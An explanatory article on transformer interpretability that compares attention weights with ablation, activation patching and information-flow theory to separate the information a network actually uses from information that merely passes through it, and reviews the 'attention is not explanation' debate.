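# Which information flows inside a neural network drive a task, and which merely pass through

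## Information that drives a task and information that passes through

A neural network computes by passing numbers between its parts, many more than any single task needs. When a language model completes "The capital of France is", these numbers may also encode how long the sentence is, how formal it sounds and whether the last word was a verb. Much of this information doesn't affect the answer, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to separate it from the information that does.

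*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. At every step, a transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each earlier word contributes to the representation of the current one. Anyone with access to the model can print these weights, and they look like a record of what the model used. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Whether the weights do show what the model used depends on what else the network does to each word.

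### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in models that also take images, small patches of the picture. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands. Each token position then has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. A language model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

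A layer has two parts, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately and a set of attention heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. The original design had eight heads per layer. Only the heads move information from one position to another, so if an early word affects a prediction made later in the text, its influence must have passed through at least one head.

Each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to make three vectors. The query comes from the position that receives information. The key comes from a position that might send some, and the value is the content it would send. For a receiving position with query $q$, the head gives source position $i$ the attention weight

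$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $k_i$ is the key at position $i$, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over every position the head may see. In a language model those are the current position and the earlier ones. The dot product $q \cdot k_i$ is a match score, large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long. The exponential makes every score positive, and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1.

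The formula alone implies that a higher score for one token lowers the weights of all the others. It also implies that no visible token ever gets a weight of exactly zero, a point that Lee and Clark (2026) build on in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*. A head therefore always lets through at least a little incidental information from useless tokens.

The head then adds up the value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by its weight:

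$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

One more matrix converts $z$ into the form that the head adds to the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. A token can have a key that matches every query and a value close to zero. What a token contributes to the head's output therefore depends on both its attention weight and its value, and a printout of the attention weights omits the value.

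### Focal and incidental flow

A flow of information between parts of a network is *focal* for a task, such as naming a country's capital, if changing or removing the flow changes some chosen measure of performance on that task. It is *incidental* if an observer can detect it but changing or removing it leaves performance the same. These are working labels, not standard terms, and they apply only relative to a task and a performance measure, so a flow can be focal for one task and incidental for another. A less obvious and more troublesome complication is that the label can also depend on how the experimenter changes or removes the flow.

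Researchers mostly test which information drives a task with ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes or blanks an input or an internal component to see what changes in the output. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one the network produced on a different input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two kinds of ablation. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which lowers the risk of feeding later layers activations that never occur in normal operation. An attribution, by contrast, is a score for how much an input or component contributed to an output. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model used, and researchers usually test this with ablation.

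### One head, three tokens

A small example shows the difference between how much weight a head gives a token, what content the token contributes, and whether the task uses that content. Suppose a head reads three tokens, A, B and C, each with a two-entry value vector, and the task depends only on the first entry of the head's output.

| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Readout if the token goes, other weights kept | Readout if the token goes, other weights rescaled |
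|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.08) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 6) | (0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each token's contribution is its weight times its value vector. With all three tokens in place, the contributions add to (0.3, 0.38), so the readout, the number the task depends on, is 0.3.

Token A receives four fifths of the attention but contributes almost nothing. Token B has less than a fifth of A's weight and supplies the whole readout. Token C has the smallest weight, yet its contribution is as long as B's because its value vector is so large. That contribution is in the second entry, which this task ignores. If another task depended on the second entry instead, C would be focal and B incidental, even though every number inside the head would be the same.

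If an experimenter deletes A and leaves the other weights as they are, the readout remains 0.3, and A looks incidental. If the experimenter also rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again, B's weight goes from 0.15 to 0.75 and the readout rises to 1.5. By that test A is focal. Both results are valid, because the two tests measure different things. Deletion without rescaling measures what A's content adds, which is nothing the task needs. Deletion with rescaling measures what the head would do if A were not there to attend to, in which case B would count five times as much. A's content is therefore incidental, but its weight is not, because it keeps B's weight low.

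Rescaling is also an ordinary choice. Blocking a head from attending to a token before the head computes its weights rescales the remaining weights, because the token drops out of the denominator. Vaswani and colleagues' method for hiding later tokens, which sets their scores to minus infinity, works the same way.

In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the most attended tokens at every head and looked for the smallest number that held the model's prediction loss within 5% of its normal value. On a corpus of web text, the language model Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens per head when the remaining tokens kept their original weights, but only 7 when those weights were rescaled to sum to 1. They could not confirm that both sets of runs used identical stretches of text, but a difference in the text is unlikely to explain so large a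 gap. For Mistral-7B, with tokens ranked by the length of their contribution and a tolerance of 10%, rescaling instead raised the number from 9 to 11. Mudarisov and colleagues show algebraically why rescaling can help or hurt. Plain deletion removes the average content of the discarded tokens from the head's output, whereas rescaling changes the output by the *difference* between that average and the average of the kept tokens, and either change can be larger. They conclude that the result depends on the intervention, and they do not call Gemma-7B's 219 extra tokens irrelevant.

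The choice of replacement for a flow matters just as much. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied prompts in which the model Gemma-2 2B sees several solved examples (a country and its capital, say) before an unsolved one. Cho and colleagues had earlier set the connections through the separators, the marks between a question and its answer, to zero. Performance fell, and they suspected that these connections carried the content of the examples. Bakalova and colleagues instead filled the connections with activations from a prompt that had random words but the same separators. This keeps the template, which zeroing removes along with the content, and it did little harm. They interpret this to mean that the model needs the separators only as a sign that a template is present. The two groups used different separators, so the earlier conclusion may still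 hold for its own prompts.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) makes the same distinction between its own method, which traces contributions, and patching. Tracing finds every component that contributed to a prediction, while patching finds those that matter for the task but not for the contrast input. For example, the task might be to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the contrast input might be the same sentence with a different starting year. A component that only registers that two digits must follow does the same thing on both inputs, so patching doesn't find it. Whether that component drives the task depends on whether producing a number counts as part of the task.

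Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measures a case of this in words that the model receives as several tokens and has to join up at the last one. Corrupting all the middle tokens at once weakened the joining signal by 1.4 times the sum of their separate effects in four-token words, and by 1.6 times in five-token words, because each middle token partly makes up for the loss of another. An experiment that removes one flow at a time will therefore tend to misclassify such flows as incidental.

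### Four cases to tell apart

An attention weight in a transformer can be high or low, and the information behind it can matter or not. This leaves at least four cases to distinguish: the model attends to information and uses it, attends to a position that carries almost no information, passes information along but never uses it, or uses information it barely attends to.

Tokens that receive attention are usually also used, often enough to explain why people trust attention weights. Mudarisov and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 2,048 tokens of web text and restricted every attention head to its 57 most attended tokens. The loss stayed within 5% of the original, whereas restricting each head to 57 random tokens raised it far more. On average, then, high weights indicate useful tokens, though they are sometimes wrong.

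Token A in the example receives attention but contributes little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found such a token in BERT, an early transformer. BERT's attention heads give large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's value vectors are short. They tend to be shorter the more weight a head gives the marker (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker adds little to the head's output. Later language models do something similar with the first token of a text, which researchers now call one kind of attention sink.

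Information is transmitted but unread when it arrives but no later component uses it, as with token C. This happens easily in the residual stream because each head works on a small slice of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and content that one layer adds persists whether or not a later layer uses it. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact off a network's activations, will still find such content. As Bakalova and colleagues write, probing "does not distinguish between information used or unused by downstream components". *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) shows both outcomes in image classifiers with feedback connections, which carried decodable information about an object's location as well as its category. Disturbing the location information on its way back to the input hurt classification at later steps, but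 neither location nor category information had any functional importance in the sideways connections of the last layer.

A model can also use information from a token that gets little direct attention, because the information arrived through intermediate tokens. Suppose the last token gives an early token an attention weight of 0.01 and gives 0.60 to a middle token, which gave 0.70 to the early one in a previous layer. The direct route has a weight of 0.01, while the indirect route has a weight of 0.60 × 0.70, or 0.42. Lee and Clark call the set of such indirect routes between two tokens their runway. The last token can attend more or less to the middle token, but it can't single out the part that came from the early token, and its own attention weights don't show where that part came from.

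In Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues cut the direct connections from the example countries to the position where the answer begins, along with most other connections. With ten examples in the prompt, the model still kept at least 90% of its accuracy. But performance collapsed when they fed corrupted countries into the links between each country and its own capital, so the information about the countries was travelling through the capitals. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) finds a relay in models that take images as well as text. At one word of the prompt, the model works out which item in the picture to read, and 16 heads then carry the result to a later colon, where the model reads the letter. When those heads were blocked from the text, the original answer survived in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when 16 random heads from the same layers were blocked.

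### What depends on the distinction

People already make decisions based on attention weights. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, list methods that crop an image to its most attended region or discard the least attended tokens to save computation. They show that a few image tokens can distort the attention map by drawing attention whatever the question is. Kadem and Zheng include accountability and control in high-stakes domains among the reasons to study mechanisms, and a misreading in those domains does more harm than a badly cropped image.

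Suppose a bank has to show that its lending model does not use an applicant's postcode. A high attention weight on the postcode could be a false alarm, because attention may still transfer almost no information from that token. A probe that recovers the postcode from a late layer could also be a false alarm, because the model may not use that information. Missing real use of the postcode would be a worse error. This could happen if the model took in the postcode early on, while processing the next line of the form. The position that produces the decision might then give the postcode itself almost no weight, and an auditor who relied on the weights would clear a model that used the postcode.

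## What can be proved about information flow and attention weights

An auditor who can't trust attention weights could instead look for a definition of information flow that comes with guarantees. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover developed one in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020). They were mainly interested in the brain, but their theory covers any network whose parts exchange signals in discrete steps, and they list artificial neural networks as one application.

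### Following a message through a network

The graph contains one copy of the network for each time step. A node at one step sends signals only to nodes at the next step, and its memory counts as a signal it sends to itself. A loop between two nodes becomes a zigzag forward in time. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the layers take the place of the time steps. Each node computes the signals it sends from the signals it receives and any random noise it generates.

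The experimenter then chooses a message M, a random quantity that enters the network at the start. In a brain experiment, M might be which of two pictures a person sees, and in the bank's case it would be the applicant's postcode. The definition should determine whether information about M flows along each connection, or edge, at a given step. The answer depends on the choice of M. Venkatesh and colleagues traced two different messages through the same Fourier transform circuit and got two different sets of edges.

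They require any definition to satisfy one property, called Broken Telephone. If no edge, including memory edges, carries information about M at some step, then no edge may carry any at a later step.

The obvious definition fails this test. It says an edge carries information about M if the edge's signal X depends statistically on M, written $I(M;X) > 0$. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing X reveals about M, and it is zero only when the two are independent. Suppose M is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and node C flips a second fair coin, Z. Node A has both values and sends node B M XOR Z, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. C sends B Z. Whatever M is, M XOR Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A's signal is independent of M, and so is Z. But B can recover M exactly by XORing its two inputs. Under the obvious definition, information about M therefore disappears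 for one step and then reappears at B.

One fix is to test whether a signal depends on M once an observer knows the signal on one other edge. This works for the example, because anyone who knows Z can recover M from M XOR Z. It fails if A mixes in two coins, since the observer then needs to know both. Conditioning on all the other edges fails when every signal has a duplicate. For example, if the network sends B a second copy of M XOR Z by another route and C keeps a copy of Z in memory, no edge adds anything to what the others already reveal.

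The definition that survives lets the observer pick which other edges to know. An edge $E$ at step $t$ has M-information flow if

$$\text{for some set } S \text{ of other edges at step } t, \quad I\big(M; X(E) \mid X(S)\big) > 0$$

where $S$ may be empty. In the XOR network, A's edge qualifies when $S$ contains C's edge, and C's edge qualifies when $S$ contains A's.

The proof that this definition satisfies Broken Telephone is short. Suppose the signals at some step jointly depend on M. If they are listed in any order, their total information about M is the sum of what each signal adds to those before it. At least one signal must therefore add information, and its edge qualifies, with the earlier signals as its set $S$. So if no edge qualifies, the signals are jointly independent of M. The nodes at the next step compute their outputs from only those signals and their own noise, so their outputs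 are also independent of M.

Venkatesh and colleagues also prove that if a node's output depends on M, an unbroken chain of qualifying edges connects the input to that node. If there were no such chain, the node would be outside the set of nodes that can be reached from the input along qualifying edges. Signals passing from that set to the rest of the network add no information about M, even in combination with other signals. It follows, one time step after another, that every node outside the set sends signals independent of M, which contradicts the assumption that the original node's output depends on M.

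These guarantees assume that M enters only at the start, that the experimenter sees every edge and every memory without error, and that each node's noise is independent of the others'. Text can violate the last assumption. For example, let M be whether a subject and its verb agree in number, in a test set with equally many of all four combinations of singular and plural. Neither word alone depends on M, but together they determine it. Because this XOR relationship is already in the input, neither word qualifies as a starting point for a path.

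Checking the definition also takes a lot of computation. A fully connected network of $N$ nodes has $N^2$ edges and $2^{N^2}$ possible sets of edges to condition on, which Venkatesh and colleagues consider prohibitive beyond five or six nodes. Sparse wiring reduces the number of sets. They cite a brain network involved in reward that has 11 nodes but only 17 of 121 possible connections, so each edge needs at most 65,536 tests. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, over 3,000 of those tests would come out positive by chance. One positive is enough to qualify an edge, so the experimenter needs a much stricter threshold and loses power to detect weak flows.

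### Unread copies and missing keys

An edge that carries an exact copy of M has M-information flow even if the receiving node discards the copy. The definition therefore identifies edges that carry information about M, whether or not they affect the output. The bank's auditor would learn that a late layer contains the postcode, which a probe could also have shown.

This problem is worse in transformers because an attention weight is never exactly zero, so at least a trace of an early token's content reaches every later position. The definition sets no minimum amount, so in exact arithmetic nearly every link downstream of the postcode would qualify.

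The tracing algorithm starts at an output node and works backwards along qualifying edges until it reaches the input, so it excludes any copy of M that doesn't lead to the output. But it keeps a copy that enters a node on the path, even if that node discards it. In the XOR network, the algorithm makes the opposite error and leaves out something the task needs. C made Z itself and received no information about M, so no path from the input runs through C, and the algorithm drops the edge from C to B. Yet B can't recover M without Z, so Z is focal for that task.

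Venkatesh and colleagues call a node like C an orphan. They argue that its edge should count as a carrier because M XOR Z and Z are statistically interchangeable. Each is a fair coin flip on its own, and the two together reveal M, so any measure based only on observation must treat them alike.

Other researchers build an intervention into the definition. Ay and Polani (2008), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, force the sender to take different values and measure how much information the receiver's state then carries about the forced value. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, cut a connection, feed the receiving end random draws from the sender's usual distribution, and measure how much the network's joint behaviour changes. In the XOR network, this second measure gives one bit for each of B's inputs, because scrambling either one leaves B's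 answer right only half the time. If B also receives a spare copy of M XOR Z that it doesn't use, the spare scores zero, even though passive recording could never distinguish it from the copy B uses.

Even these measures capture only a signal's effect on the receiver. B may respond strongly to a signal while a later node discards B's response. To find out whether the flow is focal, the experimenter has to measure the effect at the output, as ablation and activation patching do. Venkatesh and colleagues deliberately left out interventions because they assume the experimenter can only observe.

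*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) considers an investigator who can intervene on the network. It counts a network as reverse-engineered when the investigator can supply a short program that takes a description of a desired behaviour and returns a minimal set of changes that would produce it. Each change alters what one node computes at one time step. The program has to be short so that it can't simply store the whole network. The paper proves that no algorithm can reverse-engineer arbitrary networks in this sense, even with full knowledge of the wiring and of what every node computes. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary other programs compute. Particular networks may still be tractable, and the paper gives solutions for several small ones.

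### Choosing which connections to cut

Observed flows might still be a good guide to where an intervention will work. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) measured flows in small trained classifiers, cut connections and recorded what happened to the output. They knew that theory did not guarantee that flows would predict the effects of cutting. Cutting a neuron that carries plenty of information about M does nothing if all its outgoing weights are zero. A neuron that carries no information about M can also act as a gate that lets M through or blocks it, so cutting it changes how the output depends on M.

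The earlier definition gives only a yes or no, and the experiment needed amounts. They scored each neuron $V$ by the largest value that conditioning on other neurons in its layer could produce:

$$F_M(V) = \max_S \, I\big(M; X(V) \mid X(S)\big)$$

A neuron in such a network sends the same activation along all its outgoing edges, so they scored each edge by multiplying the neuron's score by the size of the edge's weight, a step they admit is a heuristic. For most of the networks, they estimated mutual information by training a classifier to predict M from the activations. If M is a balanced yes-or-no variable and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the activations must contain at least 0.53 bits about it.

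They tracked two messages at once. One was the correct label, whose flow they call accuracy flow, and the other was a protected attribute such as sex, whose flow they call bias flow. Bias at the output meant how much the network's answer revealed about the protected attribute. The data came from three sources:

- an artificial dataset in which two of the three input features were informative about the label only for one of the two groups;
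- 10,600 US census records, with high or low income as the label and sex as the attribute, which the researchers sampled so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes;
- images of the handwritten digits 4, 9, 5 and 8, where the network had to tell the pair 4 and 9 from the pair 5 and 8, and whether the digit was even or odd played the part of the protected attribute.

For each dataset, they trained 100 networks from different random starting weights. The smallest networks had one hidden layer of three neurons, and the largest, used for the digits, had five hidden layers of six neurons each. They then removed edges one at a time. The table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the resulting change in accuracy or bias. A negative number means cutting edges with more flow tended to cause a bigger drop in accuracy or bias.

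| Dataset and network | Accuracy flow, first to last layer of edges | Bias flow, first to last layer of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, small | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census, small | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, larger | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digits, deepest | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

In the early layers of the small networks, flow predicts the effect of cutting an edge. The strongest correlation, −0.77, accounts for about 59% of the variation. The relationship mostly disappears in the last layer, which Venkatesh and colleagues attribute to redundancy. Two output neurons encode the same yes-or-no answer, so the network can lose an edge to one and rely on the other. The digit network shows almost no relationship, probably because no single edge matters much in a network of that size. Part of the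 correlation elsewhere may come from the edge weights, which are a factor in the score. Cutting an edge whose weight is near zero has almost no effect, whatever its neuron carries, and the experiments include no comparison with cutting by weight alone.

It worked better to cut several edges or neurons gradually, starting with those that had the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 2. When the cuts started with the lowest ratios instead, accuracy held steady for a while and then fell, and bias rose, perhaps because more biased parts of the network may have compensated for the weakened ones. On the census data, cutting at random gave results between those of the two orders. The digit networks showed a similar trade-off but needed more cutting.

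Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that information flows can suggest where to intervene in a network. But the effects of the suggested cuts varied widely, and the analysis assumed noiseless measurements. They warn that the method needs much more testing before anyone uses it to make a real system fair. They recommend that neuroscientists use flows to shortlist brain areas, then confirm the shortlist by stimulating those areas.

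### What a head's output leaves open

The theory of M-information flow treats all signals alike and has no separate treatment of attention weights. Several other results are about the weights specifically. They are separate from the empirical dispute over whether attention weights explain what trained models do.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give a head exactly the same output. The output is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_i$, so changing the weights by small amounts $\delta_i$ leaves it the same if $\sum_i \delta_i v_i = 0$. This is one equation for each entry of a value vector. The weights must also still sum to 1, which adds the equation $\sum_i \delta_i = 0$. With 64 entries per value vector there are 65 equations, so a text of more than 65 tokens has more unknowns than equations. In a text of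 1,000 tokens, the weights can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

The three-token example from the previous section shows this once it has a fourth token, D, whose value vector (1, 0.05) lies halfway between those of A and B:

| | A | B | C | D | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, version 1 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | (0.3, 0.38) |
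| Weights, version 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | (0.3, 0.38) |

D's weight doubles and B's halves, but every later layer receives the same input. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and interpreting only the remainder, which they call effective attention.

The result assumes that the value vectors stay fixed while the weights vary. In a real model, the queries and keys determine one set of weights for a given input. The weights also change the effect of ablation, since deleting D without rescaling lowers the first entry of the output by 0.1 in version 1 and 0.2 in version 2. Non-identifiability therefore undermines the inference from a head's output to the tokens it attended to, but it doesn't determine what would happen if a token were removed.

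Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared weights with explanations that researchers compute after training. These included gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text. The theorems cover a classifier with one attention layer and a linear readout. A single head is enough to see why weights and post-hoc scores disagree. Let $u_i$ be what token $i$'s value vector would produce at the readout on its own, so that the output is $f = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$. If the experimenter deletes token $i$ and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the output falls by

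$$f - f_{-i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(u_i - f)$$

The weight scales the effect of deleting a token. The sign of the effect depends on whether the token was pulling the output up or down, which the weight can't show because it is never negative. If $u_i$ equals $f$, deleting the token changes nothing, however much attention it received. For token A in the original three-token example, the formula gives 0.8/0.2 × (0 − 0.3) = −1.2, which is why the readout rose from 0.3 to 1.5 when A was deleted. The gradient with respect to the token's match score is $\alpha_i (u_i - f)$, which has the same sign as the deletion effect but a different size.

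Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods, despite their faults, capture more than attention weights do. This is convincing for a single layer, but in a deep network $u_i$ isn't a fixed property of a token, because earlier layers have already mixed other tokens into it.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) analyses a flaw in many post-hoc methods. These methods give each token one score and treat the output as the sum of the scores, but transformers can't in general behave that way. In the simplest case, the input is the word "good" repeated, with no position information or special marker tokens. Every value vector is the same, and since the weights sum to 1, the head returns that vector whether the word occurs once or ten times. All positions remain identical after every further layer, so depth doesn't help. An additive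 model would give ten copies ten times the score of one. This argument fails if there is position information or a marker token, because the tokens then differ, but the weights still sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Leemann and colleagues replace the single score with two. Their model, SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log odds model), gives each token an importance $s_i$ and a value $v_i$, here a single number, and predicts

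$$F = \sum_i \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}\, v_i$$

SLALOM gives each token an importance, which determines how much it reduces the weight of the others, and a value, which determines which way it pushes the answer. Token A would get a high importance and a value of zero. An experimenter needs both numbers to predict that deleting A will raise the output, and no single score can express them. SLALOM has the same form as a one-layer classifier, so for a deep transformer it is an approximation that has to be fitted and tested.

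### What a transformer can retrieve cheaply

The theorems about weights mostly concern one layer. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to reason about several layers. For each position and layer, they track an information set, which contains the input positions whose content can still be recovered from the vector there. Each set starts with the position's own token, and attention can enlarge it in three ways. A head can fetch the set of the position with the highest attention score, gather some information from the whole text, or collect information from fixed positions that it picks by their place in the sequence.

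In this framework, a task needs a token if a small change to that token would change the correct answer. A network counts as able to learn the task only if its final information set contains all of these tokens. The set can also contain any number of other tokens, so the framework allows for incidental information but doesn't separate it out.

Yu and colleagues prove that a network needs many parameters for a head to fetch the content of the token with the second- or third-highest score. The number needed to get within an error $\varepsilon$ of the right answer grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and that power rises with the length of the text. In trained two-layer networks, they could recover the content of each head's top token from the resulting vector, in the best case with 8% of the error they got before training. The proof gives a theoretical reason to look at the most attended token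 first, although the network may fetch its content and never use it.

Another theorem compares one layer with two. The task is to find the smallest value of $2(1 + x \cdot y)$ over all pairs of tokens $x$ and $y$ in the input, where each token is a list of three numbers. The proof assumes that no network weight exceeds 1 in size and that the token embeddings have length at most 1. With six-dimensional heads and a text of 66 tokens, a one-layer transformer with one head needs a number of parameters at least proportional to $\varepsilon^{-7}$ to reach error $\varepsilon$, while two layers with one head each need at most a number proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1}$. Halving the error multiplies the first bound by 128 and the second by 2. The two-layer network needs fewer parameters because the first layer can match each token with its best partner, and the second only has to pick the best of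 those pairs. The attention weights in the last layer would then point to the winning token but omit its partner. This is the relay problem again, in a case where relaying is provably the efficient solution.

Yu and colleagues tested two predictions in trained two-layer networks. For a task that adds up $D$ separate searches over pairs of tokens, the framework predicts that both layers need $D$ heads. With $D$ from 2 to 6 and 64 tokens, networks with enough heads reached errors of around $10^{-5}$, and removing one head from either layer raised the error to between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. For a search over triples of tokens, the framework predicts that any network of fixed size will fail once the text is long enough. The error exceeded 0.85 at 16 tokens and approached 1 beyond 32, and doubling the number of heads or the vector size made almost no difference. This fits the prediction, but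 training can also fail on a task that a network has the capacity to solve.

All these tests use artificial tasks, and Yu and colleagues say that whether the three kinds of retrieval are relevant to real transformers needs further validation. In the token counts by Mudarisov and colleagues, Gemma-7B's heads needed more than their top token with or without rescaling, which suggests a gap between the artificial tasks and real transformers.

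## Reading attention weights directly

Theorems show that attention weights can mislead, but not how often they do in trained networks. Researchers began measuring this in 2019, mostly on architectures older than the transformer. These used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary called a hidden state. The common bidirectional kind reads from both ends, so the hidden state at each word can contain information from the whole text. One attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight and passed the weighted sum to a classifier. Many papers showed the weights as a heatmap over the words and presented it as an explanation of the prediction.

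### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a heatmap of attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They trained recurrent models to classify film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

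To test whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when one word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey or baseball, neither average exceeded 0.14.

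Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one question-answering task. They suspected that the recurrent network had caused the low correlation. The attention layer weights hidden states, but the heatmap shows words, and after the recurrent network has processed the text, a word's hidden state may hold information from anywhere in it.

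A long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is close to arbitrary, and this noise lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem, but point out that it should affect all the rankings equally. Gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by an average of more than 0.2 in τ.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested alternative attention weights by keeping the hidden states fixed and shuffling the weights 100 times per text. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally held most of the attention. For each text, the paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output probabilities by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights favoured the word "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", but the model gave a score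 of 0.01 both times. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words identify the condition and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's inputs by importance, whatever those inputs contain. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In some models, the last layer attends to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. For these models, in roughly 8% to 12% of documents, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision but zeroing a random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither changed it.

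By the deletion formula from the previous section, removing an item changes the output little if that item alone would produce nearly the same output as the whole document. If several sentences of a review all say that the food was bad, even a heavily weighted one can be removed with little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith also suggest that the evidence is spread over several sentences.

They then deleted items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed, since a good ranking should need few deletions. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer deletions than ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simple encoder, although the two papers used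 different tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), accepting the correlation results but objecting to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights that an experimenter inserts separately for each text were not produced by any trained model. Such weights are also easy to find. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number.

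"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several controls. One sets all the attention weights equal to test whether the model needs attention at all. Another takes the attention weights from the trained recurrent model and gives them to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights are arbitrary, they shouldn't help the simpler network. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

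| Task | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, its own weights | Simple network, recurrent model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

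On two news datasets, making the weights equal lowered the score by less than 0.01, so we can learn little about attention by shuffling the weights there. As Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the four tasks in the table, the simple network did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights carry information about which words matter.

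They also trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. A film-review model reached 0.405 with no loss of F1. For diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Alternative models therefore exist, but they are harder to find than alternative weights for single texts. When they gave the simple network weights from these models, its F1 dropped to 0.700 on film reviews and 0.503 on diabetes. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce different weights for question answering and sentence inference.

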